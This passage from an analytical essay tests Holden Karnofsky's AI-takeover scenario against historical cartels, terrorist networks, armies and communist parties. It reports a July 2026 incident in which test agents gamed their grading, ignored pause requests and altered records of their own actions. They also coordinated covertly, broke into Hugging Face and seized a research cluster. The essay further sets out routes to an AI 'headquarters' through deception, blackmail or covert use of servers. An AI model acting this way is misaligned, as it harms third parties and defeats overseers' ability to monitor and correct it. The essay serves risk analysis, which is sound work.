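That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one. He thinks they could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

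Karnofsky argues that people could not rely on switching the computers off, because the copies would behave well until they could strike together, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks before a civil war. In the meantime they would need what he calls an AI headquarters, a property where they could run servers without interference. They might persuade, deceive or blackmail people into renting it for them, or secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to work for the company. The headquarters could then become too dangerous to attack, as some small countries are. He thinks running very few copies would not remove the danger, because it would leave unused computers everywhere that a single escaped AI could fill with copies of itself.

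Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems would coordinate against people, and works out what would follow. His argument therefore supports the low-bar claim only for an adversary whose members can already act together, which human groups have never managed on anything like this scale.

### Do the numbers hold up?

The figure of 300 million depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Karnofsky used about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and with her estimate the same calculation gives 30 million copies. He points out that her central assumptions together, including a later arrival and a larger training run, would give more copies than he claimed. But at 2021 prices his training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so the scenario requires computing to become far cheaper by 2036.

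Data is the harder problem. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, a developer who spends as much on running a model as on training it can generate about as many tokens as the model was trained on, give or take a factor of ten. A copy that writes ten tokens a second, about three times as fast as a person talks, would produce 10¹⁷ tokens in Karnofsky's 10¹⁶ seconds. By this rule, developers would have had to train the model on roughly 10¹⁷ tokens.

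The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 7,000 times fewer. Spending the same amount on running V3 would keep about 47,000 copies working for a year, roughly the estimated membership of Mexico's two largest cartels. Allowing for the factor of ten, the number of copies could be from 5,000 to 500,000.

The ratio for the strongest models of 2026 is uncertain because their developers do not publish the figures. Two changes since 2022 have opposite effects on it. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and generates its own data, so a shortage of human writing limits training less than it did. This raises the computing power used for training relative to running. However, the models also write long chains of reasoning before they act, which raises the computing power needed for each task. On balance,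 the public evidence does not support a ratio anywhere near Karnofsky's, but a smaller ratio matters less if companies build enough computers for their customers to run hundreds of millions of copies anyway.

Extra workers also have to be given useful work. A manager who suddenly gained a million employees would need to decide what each should do, in what order, and who would check the work. Many discoveries would then have to wait for factories, clinical trials and regulators, which extra researchers at computers can speed up only slightly. These objections concern how quickly a large population of AI copies could become powerful, and do not rule out a takeover by a smaller number.

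### Which human limits would bind AI copies?

Six limits held back the human groups in earlier sections, and an AI population would escape some of them much more easily than others.

| Limit | Effect on human groups | Effect on AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Trustworthy recruits were scarce, and any newcomer could be an informer | Weak for copies, but strong for the human helpers they would need |
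| Betrayal | Members stole, defected and informed | Weaker if copies share goals, which is disputed |
| Secrecy | Messages and records exposed the group | Strong, because copies run on computers that others own and can monitor |
| Capture | Arrests removed leaders, skills and knowledge | Weak for the loss of one copy, strong for the loss of a data centre |
| Pay | Money attracted people who cared mostly about money | No wages, but large bills for chips and electricity |
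| Host economy | Cartels needed ports, banks and customers | Strong until machines can run power stations, mines and factories |

An AI population grows by copying, so it avoids the slow recruiting through friends of friends that kept terrorist networks small. This growth could matter, since very large groups in the RAND data won more often than small ones. But in Karnofsky's scenario the AI systems also need people to rent buildings, sign contracts and move money. Each person they approach could go to the police, as a terrorist network's recruits could.

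Members of a large organisation have more chances to divert resources to themselves and to colleagues who will help hide it, and each extra layer of management delays information. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that AI systems avoid the first problem completely and most of the second. The parts of an AI share the goal of the whole, so, in Wu's words, "betrayal will never happen". This may be right about a single system whose designers gave every part the same goal. It is much less certain for millions of copies that different customers have put to work on different tasks. Wu assumes that such copies would share a goal, but that is the question that most needs an answer.

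The trade-off between secrecy and control could be worse for copies of an AI system than for terrorists, because the copies' messages pass through equipment that somebody else owns. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other. A critic asked what would stop an investigator from posing as an AI and asking about the plan. A tool that lets one AI check whether another can be trusted would also help people check both. The critic therefore found it hard to imagine AI systems easily trusting each other while people could not inspect them. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems could coordinate without difficulty, but it protects people only if someone is monitoring the systems.

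Police can cripple a small group by arresting a few skilled people, but deleting one copy of an AI removes no skill, because the other copies have the same training. However, a government could disable millions of copies at once by cutting the power to a few buildings, whereas it has to find the members of a terrorist network one at a time. This is why the headquarters matters so much in Karnofsky's account.

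AI copies would depend on a host economy. If each copy needed 300 watts for its chips and cooling, 300 million copies would draw 90 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity consumption, and no one could hide a load that size. Somebody would also have to maintain the power stations and replace worn-out equipment. One of Karnofsky's critics estimated that an AI that had killed everyone would need many thousands of humanoid robots, and perhaps a million, to keep a minimal economy going. Another answered that it could run for decades on existing chips and salvaged machines while it built up the rest. Both estimates are guesses, but an AI that has to keep people alive and working needs their cooperation, as cartels do.

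Working with copies of itself would help an AI most with recruitment, and perhaps with avoiding betrayal. It would help little with keeping secrets or reducing dependence on people, at least until robots can do most physical work. Many AI systems already have trusted access, which outlaws never had.

### Would the copies be on the same side?

Matthew Barnett, who disputed Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, thinks a united group of AI systems is unlikely to take over the world violently. His first reason is that coordination improves gradually. Some AI systems may eventually work together far better than people do, but people would see power becoming more concentrated along the way and could respond before the harm became extreme. He expects that if people ever hand over control, they will do so when AI systems are only modestly better than people at coordinating.

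Wu also doubts that AI systems would share aims. Competing companies train different models, and each company adapts its models to different uses. Even two identical copies might each care about their own survival or success, as identical twins do. Rivals of comparable power would also compete. Wealth and power are unequal among people, companies and countries, but one holder very rarely has more than 80% of the total. Wu adds that a rival can block the leader's attempt to dominate without matching the leader, and that finding a way to do so usually takes less time than achieving dominance.

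Barnett's last argument is that war wastes resources and can be lost, so even a stronger side should usually prefer a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems would have a 90% chance of winning a war against humanity, and that the war would destroy 20% of everything worth having. Then fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the total to them and 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% to people. Any agreement that gives the AI systems between 72% and 92% leaves both sides better off than fighting. He thinks AI systems could become very rich within the existing system of law and trade, and so would have little reason to overthrow it.

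Critics in the same discussion answered that people may see a danger growing and still fail to act, as governments have done for decades with climate change. They also argued that rivals can take what belongs to others without uniting, as Spain did when it conquered much of the Americas while quarrelling with England. Barnett replied that the colonial powers and their victims had separate legal systems, whereas AI systems will inherit ours. The conquests give the critics some support, because the Spaniards fought each other in both Mexico and Peru and still won. But the Spaniards came to conquer, while AI systems begin as tools that people own and supervise.

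The most serious answer is that any lead held by AI systems with goals unlike people's may be temporary, because people may soon use AI to learn how to build AI that reliably shares their goals. The systems would then have to use their lead before they lost it. A deal would be hard to reach quickly. In the example above, people would have to hand over at least 72% of what they have and trust the other side to leave them the rest. The AI systems would have to trust people too. If they owned 95% of the world's capital but had no vote, a human government could tax it all away. Barnett found this argument significantly stronger than the others and suggested giving AI systems legal rights to reduce their reasons for revolt. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

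Critics also disputed Barnett's account of how much an AI would lose by going to war. An AI that expected to build on a vast scale beyond Earth might regard the destruction of a war here as trivial, and might see people as a threat for as long as they could create rival AI systems. If so, the 20% loss in the example shrinks towards zero, and so does the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. Barnett's argument about rivalry is stronger than his argument about losses, because it doesn't depend on how ambitious an AI's goals are.

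### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI gave a test of hacking skill to tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of AI models that carry out long tasks without supervision. The agents were supposed to work alone, but in July 2026 about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The fullest account of how they cooperated is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

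The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many had tasks with no solution, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents looked for a way to make a false answer pass, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked. The effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's marking didn't include the check they were trying to fool.

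The agents organised themselves quickly. More than 50 were using the message board within a few hours of its first message, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by a Redwood researcher, reports that they had a general method of cheating within four hours. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After one agent posed as another by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

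Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to others. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left, or little hope of a passing score, and pressed them to volunteer. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Terrorist networks took years to build the personal trust that such cooperation usually requires.

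Still, OpenAI writes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Another agent hesitated, then carried on when a second agent posted that it had permission. Most of this activity came from copies of a single model, so Wu's claim that an AI's parts never work against the whole does not extend to copies with separate tasks.

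In this incident, copies with different tasks and no common employer pooled their work, sometimes to their own disadvantage, which supports Karnofsky's premise more than Barnett's argument would suggest. But nearly all of them had the same narrow goal, getting past the marking, and a general method would help every agent that had it. Agents with different goals for the world would have had much less reason to cooperate. Greenblatt also reports that the copies only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

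The agents gained entry to computers and some private data, but nobody at Hugging Face or OpenAI took orders from them. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The day before, a large share of the agents, including all the main attack coordinators METR identified, had stopped running at about the same time, and activity fell sharply. METR does not know why they stopped. A terrorist group that lost its leaders all at once might never recover. But a later batch of agents found the message board and took up the signing system, because the kind of written record that endangers a human group had preserved the earlier agents' methods.

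The agents also came closer to a headquarters than the attack on Hugging Face suggests. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's networks and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, although one internal team had noticed activity on a message board in late May. Weak defences gave the agents time, as Karnofsky would expect. However, once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the runs. The agents had no servers, money or territory of their own to carry on with.

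OpenAI says that its usual safeguards were not running during the test. It estimates that its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face succeeded, and that in later tests the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold with the setup its customers use. METR did not check these findings. It had to use AI models to analyse the transcripts, and warns that the models were often unreliable. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, so skilled AI work could still be expensive in 2026.

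One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot", and OpenAI uses the same phrase. It was a warning about loss of control over AI agents, and OpenAI responded by pausing part of the training of its newest models. Karnofsky expected scattered incidents like this and predicted, correctly so far, that they would not make the whole world stop using AI.

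### Armies and communist parties

Human organisations that had both numbers and discipline offer another test of Karnofsky's argument. If these were enough, the largest armies and ruling parties should have come closest to ruling the world. Some did get much further than any cartel. In May 1945 the Soviet Union had about 11 million people in its armed forces and controlled most of eastern Europe. By the 1980s communist parties governed about a third of humanity.

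The Soviet army stopped roughly where it met the Western armies, and the United States alone had about 12 million people in uniform. Numbers are an advantage only over opponents who have fewer, and every great power that built a mass army faced others that had done the same. Likewise, a population of 300 million AI copies would be far less dangerous if another 300 million comparable systems were defending people against it. Karnofsky answers that the total number of AI systems is what counts, because the ones people rely on would join the others. His case therefore depends on rival systems failing together.

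Shared beliefs didn't hold the communist parties together either. Their leaders had read the same books and called for the same world revolution, but the Soviet-led bloc expelled Yugoslavia's party in 1948. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and China invaded communist Vietnam in 1979. Each party governed a country, and its leaders cared about that country's territory and their own position. Copies of one model might divide in a similar way if they worked for different governments for years. But they would start out more alike than Stalin and Mao did, and a developer could keep resetting them to the same state.

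Discipline also made some reports less accurate. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials claimed harvests far larger than the real ones because their superiors demanded success. The state took grain on the basis of those claims, and tens of millions of people starved. Although the party had members in every village, it either did not learn in time what was happening or did not act on what it knew. Similarly, some AI agents in the July incident altered the records of their own actions because they expected the marking system to check them. A population of copies trained to score well might give its own coordinators equally unreliable reports.

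The size of these parties was partly a result of their success. The Bolsheviks were a small party in early 1917, but the Soviet party had about 19 million members by the late 1980s, when membership helped people get good jobs. Few members defended the party in 1991. The Chinese Communist Party now has more than 100 million members, about a third of Karnofsky's 300 million, but it had about 4.5 million when it took power in 1949. Human movements usually have to win before they can grow so large, and no human adversary on record has reached that size first. AI copies could, because companies would pay to run them.

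These organisations are also an imperfect test because the Chinese party has shown little sign of wanting to govern other continents, and because after 1945 nuclear weapons made an attack on another great power close to suicidal for anyone. The failure of the largest parties to rule the world therefore suggests that numbers and discipline are not enough when rivals have them too, but it is much weaker evidence about an adversary whose rivals depend on copies of it to run their armies.
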